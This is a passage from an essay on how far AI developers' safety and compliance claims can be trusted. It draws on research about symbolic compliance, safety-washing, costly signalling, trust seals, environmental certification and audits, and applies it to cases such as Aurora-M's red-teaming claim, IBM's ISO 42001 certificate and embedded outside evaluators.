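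The system works poorly when the real predecessor is obscure. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider argue that a scientist's reputation is the sum of separate decisions by individual scientists, who credit whoever they first hear about, and not an award from the community as a body. One of their cases is the Schelling model, a famous checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, named after Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on work from twenty years earlier. Schelling did nothing wrong, and he later wrote a popular book that brought the idea to a much wider audience.

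In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in a well-known proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell rediscovered the flaw in 1964 and became known for it.

Rubin and Schneider also modelled how news of discoveries spreads through a network of scientists. When two people in the model make the same discovery, members of marginalised groups can lose the credit because of their position in the network, even if they are equally skilled and nobody is biased against them. The protein races offer some support. When a less established team beat a better-known one, the better-known team still received more citations on average, 17.5 to 15.1.

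Open-model developers face the same problem. A large company's announcement can easily draw attention away from a volunteer group's earlier release, particularly if that release is in a language few reviewers read. Synced repeated Aurora-M's claim, which shows that even a specialist outlet may not check such claims.

### Claims that run ahead of practice

A claim may do some good even if the work behind it falls short. In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend companies that describe their social responsibility more ambitiously than their conduct yet justifies. They argue that announcing an ideal can help bring it about, because employees and outsiders can then hold the company to it. Critics usually call this gap between talk and conduct hypocrisy, but a company that avoided it by promising only what it already did might never improve.

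An AI developer could be pushed to live up to its claims in the same way. Suppose a firm calls its models "responsibly tested" after a hasty week of red-teaming. An engineer who wants more time for tests before the next release can quote that claim to a manager, and a customer can ask to see the test results.

This argument fits promises better than priority claims. If a team promises to red-team every model before release, people can demand next year that it do so. A claim to be the first to red-team a model gives them less to demand, because it remains true even if the team never tests another. The Aurora-M team's call for red-teaming under the laws of several countries is closer to aspirational talk than the paper's title is.

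The argument also depends on someone noticing the gap and being able to press for change. Employees, customers and journalists may do this at a large firm. Volunteers who post a model and move on may face no such pressure, and their claim can stay online for years without changing anyone's practice.

### Does the second safe model add less than the first?

Strevens's argument for rewarding only the first depends on later successes adding little. This is plausible for discovering the structure of a molecule, but safety tuning is different because each released model carries its own risk, and making one model safer doesn't protect people who use another.

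Suppose ten open models each give 1,000 harmful answers a month, and safety tuning would prevent half of those answers. Tuning any one of the models prevents 500 harmful answers a month, whether it is tuned first or last. If only the first team receives credit, the developers of the other nine models have nothing to gain from the priority rule, although their models account for 4,500 of the 5,000 preventable answers.

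Later models may matter even more when users are determined to do harm, because those users can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If nine of ten equally capable models refuse to help with a cyber-attack, an attacker will use the tenth, so most of the benefit comes only when the last developer adds safeguards.

Defenders of the priority rule reasonably reply that the discovery is the reusable method, and the individual model is only its first application. Suppose a team needs 200 working days to develop a safety dataset and a way of using it, and another team can copy both in 20. Ten teams would need 2,000 days working separately, but 380 if one published its method and the other nine copied it. A second team that took 200 days to invent the same method would add very little, as Strevens's argument requires. On this view, the priority rule is right to reward inventing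 the method, and the other nine models benefit because the method is published.

The reply holds only for work that other developers can reuse. They can apply a dataset or testing procedure to another model, but a good test score applies only to the model tested. The other nine teams also need a reason to spend their 20 days, since they can no longer be first and the market may not reward them. Credit for being first can therefore motivate teams to invent safety methods, but getting other teams to adopt those methods requires some other reward or a legal requirement.

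Reviewers and funders therefore have a reason to look at exactly what a team claims to have done first. Aurora-M's original title described the model as a first, but the dataset was the part of the project that could make other models safer.

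## The case that compliance claims become box-ticking

A legal requirement can push developers to adopt a safety method after someone else has received the credit for inventing it. But developers can also respond with what sociologists call symbolic compliance, adopting the visible marks of obeying a rule without changing the conduct the rule aims at. If this is common in AI, a developer may get most of the benefits of safety work with little of the effort by using a phrase like "red-teamed according to the executive order."

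### Why organisations adopt forms that don't guide their work

Most theorists in the 1970s held that organisations set up departments and written procedures to help coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, pointed out that this fitted badly with what researchers had seen, which was that staff often broke the rules and many decisions were never carried out. They proposed that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper. An organisation with the expected departments and policies gains legitimacy, which brings it money and protects it from blame, whether or not the structures improve its work.

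In one of their examples, the owner of a building needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. A company may likewise pay for economic forecasts that no one reads or believes, because managers whose plans fail can then show investors that they acted prudently. They also write that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services."

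These structures often interfere with the work. General rules don't fit every case, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils at a particular school, and rules from different authorities can conflict. Meyer and Rowan consider several responses and find a flaw in each. An organisation that rejects the approved forms loses support, one that admits its structure doesn't match its work discredits itself, and one that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements are inadequate.

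They call the stable solution decoupling, in which an organisation lets its practice diverge from its stated policy. Staff do what the situation demands, while the formal structure stays intact for outsiders to see.

Decoupling can last because few people look closely. In Meyer and Rowan's account, hospitals try to ignore cure rates and judge themselves by whether they treat patients, and inspections become ceremonies. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value, because relying on a category is more predictable than inspecting the work.

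"Red-teamed" can serve as a category of this kind. If buyers accept the word, they don't have to read any test results and developers don't have to publish them.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders struggle to judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but a court can't so easily discredit a high-school graduate. An open-weight model falls somewhere between the two. Anyone can download and test it, so outsiders have far more access to it than to a classroom. But even a small test like Aurora-M's needed several raters, seven languages and many judgements about what counts as harmful. Most people who read a compliance claim will never run such a test.

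Compliance claims can become box-ticking without fraud. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse, and they suggest that public displays of good faith can commit staff to making things work behind the scenes. They offer a theory illustrated with examples, which explains why box-ticking might happen but not how often it does. They end by proposing ways to test the theory, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

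### How employers gave a vague law its meaning

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act did not clearly define "discrimination", according to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a guide to Edelman's work from the podcast Talking About Organizations. Edelman argued in a 1992 article that when a law is ambiguous, regulates organisations' procedures and is weakly enforced, organisations have to work out for themselves what compliance means.

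An employer that wants to show it obeys the law, but has no test it can pass, creates something visible, such as an equal opportunity office or a complaints procedure. Personnel managers design these structures and recommend them to other firms. They have a professional interest in doing so because the new offices need people to run them. If a structure survives a legal challenge, or never faces one, other employers copy it. Once enough have copied it, a firm without one looks careless.

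Courts can reinforce box-ticking by giving it legal weight. In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors examined employers' belief that a complaints procedure would protect them from liability, even if it did little to reduce discrimination. According to Talking About Organizations' account of their findings, judges could come to accept such a procedure as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort. When they did, employers had helped shape the law they were supposed to obey. Judges could also reject this defence and hold the employer liable.

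The 2023 executive order on AI resembled the laws that Edelman described. It set no pass mark, and NIST at first provided no guidance, so developers had to decide what red-teaming involved. If other developers had copied Aurora-M's 40 test prompts, and officials had later based a standard on common practice, testing with 40 prompts might have come to count as compliance. The order ended too early to show whether this would have happened.

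The order almost certainly did not apply to Aurora-M, so its team, unlike the employers Edelman studied, had no lawsuit or penalty to fear. The team could still gain legitimacy by naming the order, and in Meyer and Rowan's account, legitimacy is a sufficient motive.

Vague rules are useful when nobody yet knows which tests work, because they leave developers free to experiment. But developers may all settle on whichever test is easiest to copy before anyone has compared the results.

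### Policy without practice, and practice without effect

Sociologists have mostly used "decoupling" for a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue from a review of earlier research that this usage hides a more common and more consequential gap, between means and ends. An organisation with a means–ends gap does what it promised, but the work does little to achieve its purpose.

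Aurora-M calls its safety instructions "human-reviewed" but discloses that the team only spot-checked some of them, which is a mild example of a gap between policy and practice. A serious case would be a company that promises outside testing before every release but skips it when a rival launches first.

Safety tuning can fail to achieve its purpose even when developers do it thoroughly. Suppose a team spends three months teaching an open-weight model to refuse questions about weapons and documents every step. If someone can undo the tuning by retraining the model on a hundred examples, as researchers have done with some safeguards, the work protects ordinary users but barely slows a person who wants a weapon. The team could still truthfully claim to have followed its policy in full.

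An auditor who checks only whether developers did what they promised would catch a company that skipped its tests but pass a team with a fragile safeguard. To find that weakness, the auditor would also have to try to remove the safeguard.

According to Bromley and Powell, when organisations try to monitor activities whose connection to the goal is unclear, their internal structures also grow more complex, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their core goals. Such a diversion could harm a small AI team's safety work. Suppose the team has planned 60 working days of safety testing, and a new guideline requires 30 days of documentation. If it has no other time to spare, its safety file will be much better, but it will do only half the planned testing.

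Organisations can drift into decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, without anyone intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged unintentionally. This could easily happen at a large AI company, where a policy team might publish a testing standard that engineers in another office have never read. A gap between a claim and the work behind it therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone meant to deceive.

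### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Critics of technology companies have made the argument more bluntly, and they tend to suspect deception. Their terms derive from "greenwashing", a word coined to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment while also saving on laundry. In 2018 the technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner wrote about "ethics washing", in which companies promote ethical principles to escape regulation. He also warned of "ethics shopping", in which companies pick whichever principles suit them. A developer making compliance claims can similarly look through the available laws and guidelines and cite one that it already meets.

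The legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed with critics in 2020 that companies misuse the language of ethics, but objected to "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing moral reasoning about technology for that reason. A reader who assumes that all compliance claims are empty makes a similar mistake, and will ignore careful developers along with careless ones.

Writers on online forums about AI risk began using the term "safety-washing" in 2022 and 2023 to mean misleading people into thinking that an AI product is safe, or that its maker treats safety as a high priority. A company might do this by choosing a convenient definition of safety, or by publicising a safety team that has little power.

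The forum writers listed several harms. When companies use "safety" loosely, researchers and the public lose track of which problems matter. People may work for a company or give it money because they misunderstand what it does. A false sense of progress can delay other precautions. Finally, a company that already gets credit for looking safe has less reason to spend money on making its work safe.

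The loss of incentive is the harm most relevant to compliance claims, and it affects honest developers too. If buyers can't tell thorough red-teaming from a token effort, the thorough team gains no market advantage from its extra work. Animal welfare campaigners make the same complaint about egg cartons with pictures of pretty farms, which undercut the few farmers who have paid to treat their hens better.

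Some forum readers disliked the new term "safety-washing". They argued that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about what makes AI safe. One researcher may count reducing sexist output as safety work, while another reserves the word for preventing human extinction, and the second could accuse the first of safety-washing when they merely disagree. This is a good objection to applying the term to a company's whole research programme, but it has less force against a specific claim, such as "human-reviewed", that outsiders can compare with a record of the work. Narrower wording also helps, and some writers proposed "existential safety" for work on the extinction risk. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* later gave "safety-washing" a more measurable meaning, based on how closely safety scores follow general ability.

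The forum discussions were mostly arguments from analogy. They give a plausible account of how empty safety claims could do harm, but include no count of empty claims.

### When NeurIPS required impact statements

AI researchers went through one large trial of compulsory disclosure in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference required authors to state their work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society. Authors who foresaw no such effects could say so. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate but could not reject a paper solely because it was not. The rule was thus open to interpretation, regulated a procedure and was weakly enforced. Edelman expected organisations to define compliance for themselves under these conditions.

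Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted a sample of the statements by theme. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, and some included recommendations for reducing harm. They varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. This is mixed evidence for the box-ticking view, because people who only wanted to satisfy a rule would have had little reason to recommend anything.

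Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference and examined, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that organisers who set future requirements should create the right incentives, explain clearly what they expect, and encourage open discussion. If the box-ticking view is right, problems would be most likely with the incentives and the guidance.

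Coding the statements could not show whether writing them changed anyone's research. Many authors probably wrote theirs shortly before the deadline, after finishing their experiments, so any effect could only appear in their next project. A better test would follow authors over several years and compare them with similar researchers who published at conferences without the requirement.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. For one item, authors answered yes, no or not applicable to whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society, which was literally box-ticking. But the checklist also covered things reviewers could verify, such as whether authors had reported error bars or provided their code. Reviewers can catch a false answer to those questions more easily than they can prove that a vague paragraph about society was insincere.

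### Formal measures that changed conduct

The box-ticking view would be too pessimistic if some formal measures reliably changed what organisations do. There is good evidence that they can from civil rights law, where Edelman had found so much symbolic compliance.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined seven measures that US employers adopted to bring more women and black people into management. They used workforce figures that 708 private workplaces filed with the government between 1971 and 2002, and surveyed the same workplaces about when they adopted each measure. They then estimated how the make-up of management changed after adoption, controlling for lasting differences between workplaces, changes over time that affected all of them, and factors such as the local labour market.

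The table gives Kalev and colleagues' estimates of how much each measure changed a group's share of management jobs, relative to its share just before adoption. Asterisks mark changes statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +7.6%* | 0% | +4.2%* |
| Diversity committee | +13.9%* | +29.8%* | +10.0%* |
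| Full-time diversity staff | +8.9%* | +14.3%* | +14.3%* |
| Diversity training | 0% | −5.9%* | +4.5% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +5.0% | 0% | −8.3%* |
| Networking programmes | +6.7%* | 0% | −10.0%* |
| Mentoring programmes | −0.5% | +23.5%* | +4.8% |

Committees and full-time staff helped all three groups, and affirmative action plans helped two. Training produced no significant gain for any of them. Yet 39% of the workplaces had adopted training, while fewer than 20% had a committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. This pattern fits the theory of symbolic compliance, although employers may also have believed that training worked or found it easy to buy.

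These percentages are large partly because the groups started from small shares. Diversity committees raised black women's share of management by nearly 30%, but only from 1.4% to 1.8%. The government figures put nearly all managers in one category, so the study can't show whether anyone moved beyond the lowest rank.

Employers were not assigned their measures at random, and those that set up committees may already have been more committed to change. To test for this, Kalev and colleagues repeated the analysis for each measure using only the workplaces that adopted it at some point, and found much the same pattern. This makes the result more credible, but an employer may still have set up a committee just when it became serious about hiring.

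### What set the effective measures apart

Kalev and colleagues attribute the pattern to responsibility. A committee, a diversity manager or the officer in charge of an affirmative action plan has the job of checking progress regularly and proposing remedies. If a manager attends a training course once a year and then goes back to old habits, nobody is responsible for noticing. Kalev and colleagues cite Meyer and Rowan on this point, so their study refines the theory of decoupling more than it refutes it.

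Affirmative action plans, which look much like paperwork, show that a policy can improve practice even when firms fall well short of it. From 1971 the government ordered its contractors to assess their workforces every year, write goals and timetables for fair representation, and put a member of staff in charge who had authority, resources and access to top management. The goals were far too optimistic. Kalev and colleagues describe an earlier study of 3,091 contractors in which Jonathan Leonard found that virtually no employer reached its goals, but that setting them still had a positive effect.

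Other measures also tended to work better where someone had responsibility. Among employers without a government contract, the odds of a manager being a white woman fell by about 9% after the firm introduced diversity training. The odds rose by about 11% among contractors, which typically had to put somebody in charge of compliance, so training that was an empty exercise in some firms could apparently be useful in others.

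Signing a government contract made employers subject to affirmative action rules, but did not by itself increase diversity. Kalev and colleagues found that federal compliance reviews, which 32% of the contractors underwent, raised the shares of white women and black men in management. A developer's announcement that its model falls under a strict law is about as informative as an employer's announcement of a government contract. Readers would learn more from hearing that a regulator had examined the model.

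Kalev and Dobbin's later study of more than 800 firms, *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, supports the distinction between paper and practice. They report that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces, mentoring and recruitment led by managers were very effective. Their interviews with managers documented why these programmes worked.

An AI developer could borrow the features that helped by giving one person the authority to delay a release, having that person track harmful answers across versions, and letting outsiders inspect the records. A compliance claim that described such arrangements would be more useful than one that only named a law.

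Two differences make the comparison with AI uncertain. Employers had to report the same figures to the government every year, and those figures directly measured the outcome the diversity programmes were meant to change, whereas a model's safety score only indirectly indicates how much harm the model will do. Responsibility is also harder to maintain in a volunteer project, whose members may move on soon after the release.

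## The case that a claim is worth what it would cost to fake

Readers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one have the same problem as employers choosing among job applicants. Economists suggest looking for a costly signal, an act that informs observers because it costs less for those who have the claimed quality than for those who lack it. On this view, a safety claim deserves trust only if it would have cost a careless developer too much to make.

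### How a signal separates people

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines an employer who can see how much education applicants have but can't tell before hiring how productive they will be. Some applicants produce goods worth 1 and others goods worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. To isolate the signal, Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive.

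Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting this requirement raises an applicant's wage by 1. It costs a less productive applicant *y*, so they won't study if *y* is above 1. It costs a more productive applicant *y*/2, so they will study if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive proves correct.

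A signal can inform employers and still waste resources. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units makes productive applicants study longer without improving the sorting. If half the applicants are of each kind, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5. The signal leaves both groups worse off, because productive applicants keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education and the others earn 1.

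Spence also shows that a requirement can persist even when meeting it conveys no information. If half the applicants are of each kind and the requirement is below 0.5 units, all of them may meet it, because the employer would assume that anyone who didn't was less productive. A safety badge could persist in the same way, with every developer getting one for fear of looking careless.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose a claim brings a developer downloads, funding and prestige worth 10. If making the claim costs a careful developer 6 and a careless one 14, the careful developer gains 4 and the careless one would lose 4. Only careful developers make the claim, so readers can rely on it. If it costs both 1, both gain 9, so everyone makes the claim and readers learn nothing from it.

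### How much checking a cheap claim needs

A cheap claim can still be informative if somebody checks it. Suppose a false claim costs 1 to make, outsiders expose it with probability *p*, and exposure brings a penalty *F*. A careless developer then expects to gain

10 − 1 − *pF*

so a false claim pays unless *pF* is greater than 9.

| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed to deter a false claim |
|---|---|
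| 1% | more than 900 |
| 10% | more than 90 |
| 20% | more than 45 |
| 50% | more than 18 |
| 90% | more than 10 |

If a false claim brings a reward of 10 and takes effort worth 1 to fake, the penalty needed to deter it depends on the chance of exposure. When outsiders expose one false claim in ten, the penalty has to be more than 90, or nine times the reward. If exposure also takes away the reward, that loss of 10 counts towards the penalty. Once the chance of exposure is above 90%, losing the reward is enough to deter faking.

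Large penalties also hurt honest developers, because checkers make mistakes. With a penalty of 90, an honest developer who has a 5% chance of being wrongly exposed loses 4.5 on average. Checking more often allows a smaller penalty.

Large penalties are also hard to impose on people with little to lose. Spence's model covers people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty. Volunteers who release one AI model and disband are in a similar position. A company that expects to sell software under its own name for decades has more to lose from a false claim, even if it faces no legal penalty.

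### Safety tuning and independent tests

Safety tuning on a few thousand examples is a poor signal of a team's care, because it costs careful and careless teams about the same. Another team could now download Aurora-M's training pairs and use them without reading any. A careless team might even spend less than a careful one, since it can skip the human review.

Safety tuning can still improve a model even if readers learn little from it about how careful the developers were. This is the opposite of Spence's example, in which education is informative although it improves nobody's work.

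An independent test with published results costs a careless team more than a careful one, because the careless team is more likely to get a bad result. Suppose testers charge every team 4, and a published bad result costs a team another 20. A careful team with a 10% chance of a bad result has an average cost of 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, while a careless team with a 50% chance has an average cost of 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14. With a reward of 10, only the careful team will agree to the test.

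The signal fails if developers can hide bad results. A careless team would then pay 4 for an even chance of announcing a pass worth 10, and gain 1 on average. So when a developer announces that outsiders tested its model, readers need to know whether those outsiders were free to publish a failing result.

### Seals that untrustworthy websites could get

Website owners faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when visitors couldn't tell which sites would misuse their personal details. Companies such as TRUSTe sold privacy seals to sites that appeared honest. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than those without.

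He used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites automatically. Its software gave a different email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. His sample covered roughly half a million popular sites, of which 924 had a TRUSTe seal. Based on SiteAdvisor's data, 50 of those 924 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without a seal.

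A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year but relied mainly on applicants to assess themselves, so a bad site could pay the same fee as a good one and get the same seal. It also had little reason to turn customers away. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything.

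BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, vetted sites more strictly. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with the seven or so expected at the rate for sites without its seal. The difference could be due to chance. The scheme grew slowly, built up a backlog and eventually closed to new applicants.

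TRUSTe disputed the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that some of the bad sites Benjamin Edelman had named were no longer members, and that its database had listed another by mistake. A strict test alone can't explain the gap, because SiteAdvisor applied the same test to sites with and without seals. Complex sites had more ways to fail, but TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

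Edelman suggests that a seal can survive even when sites with it are worse than sites without it, because visitors learn slowly and later members can exploit the reputation that trustworthy early members built. Archived membership lists fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later tested as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. A safety label for AI models could decline in the same way if careful developers adopted it first.

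### Two environmental programmes with different results

Studies of factories can show whether members of a programme improve after joining, which a single comparison of websites can't. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association began in 1989. The public had lost confidence in the industry, especially after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

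Members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. One code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

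King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than other companies. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies.

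The higher pollution among members doesn't prove that dirty firms joined to use the label to hide their pollution. Many belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join afterwards. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. The finding that members improved no faster is stronger evidence against the programme, though the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

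Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found a more favourable result for ISO 14001, an environmental standard from the International Organization for Standardization. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibility and arrange to correct problems. It must also pass an outside audit and renew its certificate every year. Like Responsible Care, the standard governs management and sets no limit on pollution.

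Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. Certified facilities were out of compliance with the law 11.4% of the time, and the others 12.5%. Because the two groups differed in other ways, Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities would seek a certificate and adjusted for this. They estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

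Most of that estimated benefit depends on the adjustment, since the raw gap was only about one point. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's past emissions affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash got similar results from several other models, but those models all used the same observational data. Potoski and Prakash also measured legal compliance, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution.

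### Whether outside audits explain the difference

An obvious explanation is that ISO 14001 had outside auditors and Responsible Care did not. Potoski and Prakash conjecture this because the managers and regulators they interviewed often said that audits discouraged shirking. They had no certified but unaudited facilities for comparison. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King also writes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, alongside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

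Responsible Care later provided a more direct test by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 chemical plants followed from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same change to study 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

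These studies don't rule out a small benefit, but they are strong evidence against the idea that adding an outside auditor is enough. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests one reason audits can fail. Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they chose and paid. Some auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the required pollution readings.

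Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 such plants to a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
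- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

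Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each one contributed. The experiment also took place under a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, while a developer who publishes a voluntary safety claim usually faces no comparable threat. Even so, it is the best evidence here that an audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

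### Proposals to verify claims about AI

AI researchers have proposed similar checks for several years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argued that developers should make claims that outsiders can verify. It recommended third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of AI incidents, and more computing power for academics so they could test companies' claims about their own systems.

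*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system for "frontier" developers, meaning those whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using confidential information, such as training records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm through internal use or theft even if it is never released to the public.

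Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover particular systems. The second requires more access and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

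A reader who sees "audited" therefore needs to know the level of the audit. By this scale, auditors would have struggled to catch a company that set out to mislead them, even in the best audits at the start of 2026.

Several of the proposals resemble the changes in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and new payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also want a separate body to oversee auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. They warn that without high standards, audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

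Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from a larger market for audits. Personnel managers had a similar interest in recommending equal opportunity offices to employers. The contributors' interest is a reason to judge the proposals on evidence from other industries, which supports the emphasis on auditors' independence.

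Audits can also go out of date. A company can change a model on its own servers at any time, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. The released file of an open-weight model stays the same, so anyone can test it again years later, but the findings don't cover copies that users have tampered with.

### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest AI equivalent to ISO 14001. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. To get a certificate, an organisation has to set policies for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and review its own performance. An outside auditor then checks that this management system exists and operates. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or any other threshold that a model must meet.

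When IBM released its open Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, it called them the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification. Taken literally, this is misleading, because the standard certifies an organisation's management system, not a model. A more accurate claim would be that IBM was the first developer of open models to have a certificate covering how it develops them.

That version of IBM's claim may well be true, but the word "open" narrows it considerably. Anthropic, whose main models are closed, had announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. To refute IBM's claim, a rival would need an earlier certificate whose stated scope covered developing open models. IBM could also make the claim only because the standard was less than two years old.

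IBM's claim is still harder to fake than the title of the Aurora-M paper. An outside auditor had to examine IBM's processes, whereas the Aurora-M team needed nobody's approval to name the executive order. A buyer can reasonably infer that IBM has people responsible for AI risks and procedures for handling them. The buyer can't learn from the certificate how often Granite gives dangerous advice or how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

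Evidence on ISO 14001 suggests that such certificates may improve conduct, but later evidence on Responsible Care casts doubt on this. Researchers could test this for AI by comparing the models that developers released before and after certification with those that uncertified developers released over the same years.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Late in 2026, two leading developers gave outside evaluators much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

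OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish makes these arrangements a costly signal, because a company that expected bad findings would be reluctant to admit evaluators whose reports it couldn't suppress. The exceptions weaken the signal if a company uses them broadly. A delay could let it launch a model before buyers learned of a fault, and a narrow scope could keep evaluators away from the weakest safeguards.

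Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners answer to a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. The AI evaluators are there by agreement with the company, which could decline to renew that agreement after a critical report. If the evaluators publish something damaging and keep their access, readers will have better evidence of their independence.

### What small teams can afford

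Critics can fairly object that requiring expensive proof favours rich laboratories. Potoski and Prakash cite an estimate that setting up and auditing an ISO 14001 system costs $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and they found that larger facilities were more likely to join. A volunteer project like Aurora-M could hardly pay that much.

In the earlier example, suppose the testers' fee of 4 feels like 12 to a small team because it has so little money. Even if the team is careful, the test now costs it 12 + 0.1 × 20 = 14, more than the reward of 10. The team skips the test, and readers who trust only tested models will mistake the team for a careless one.

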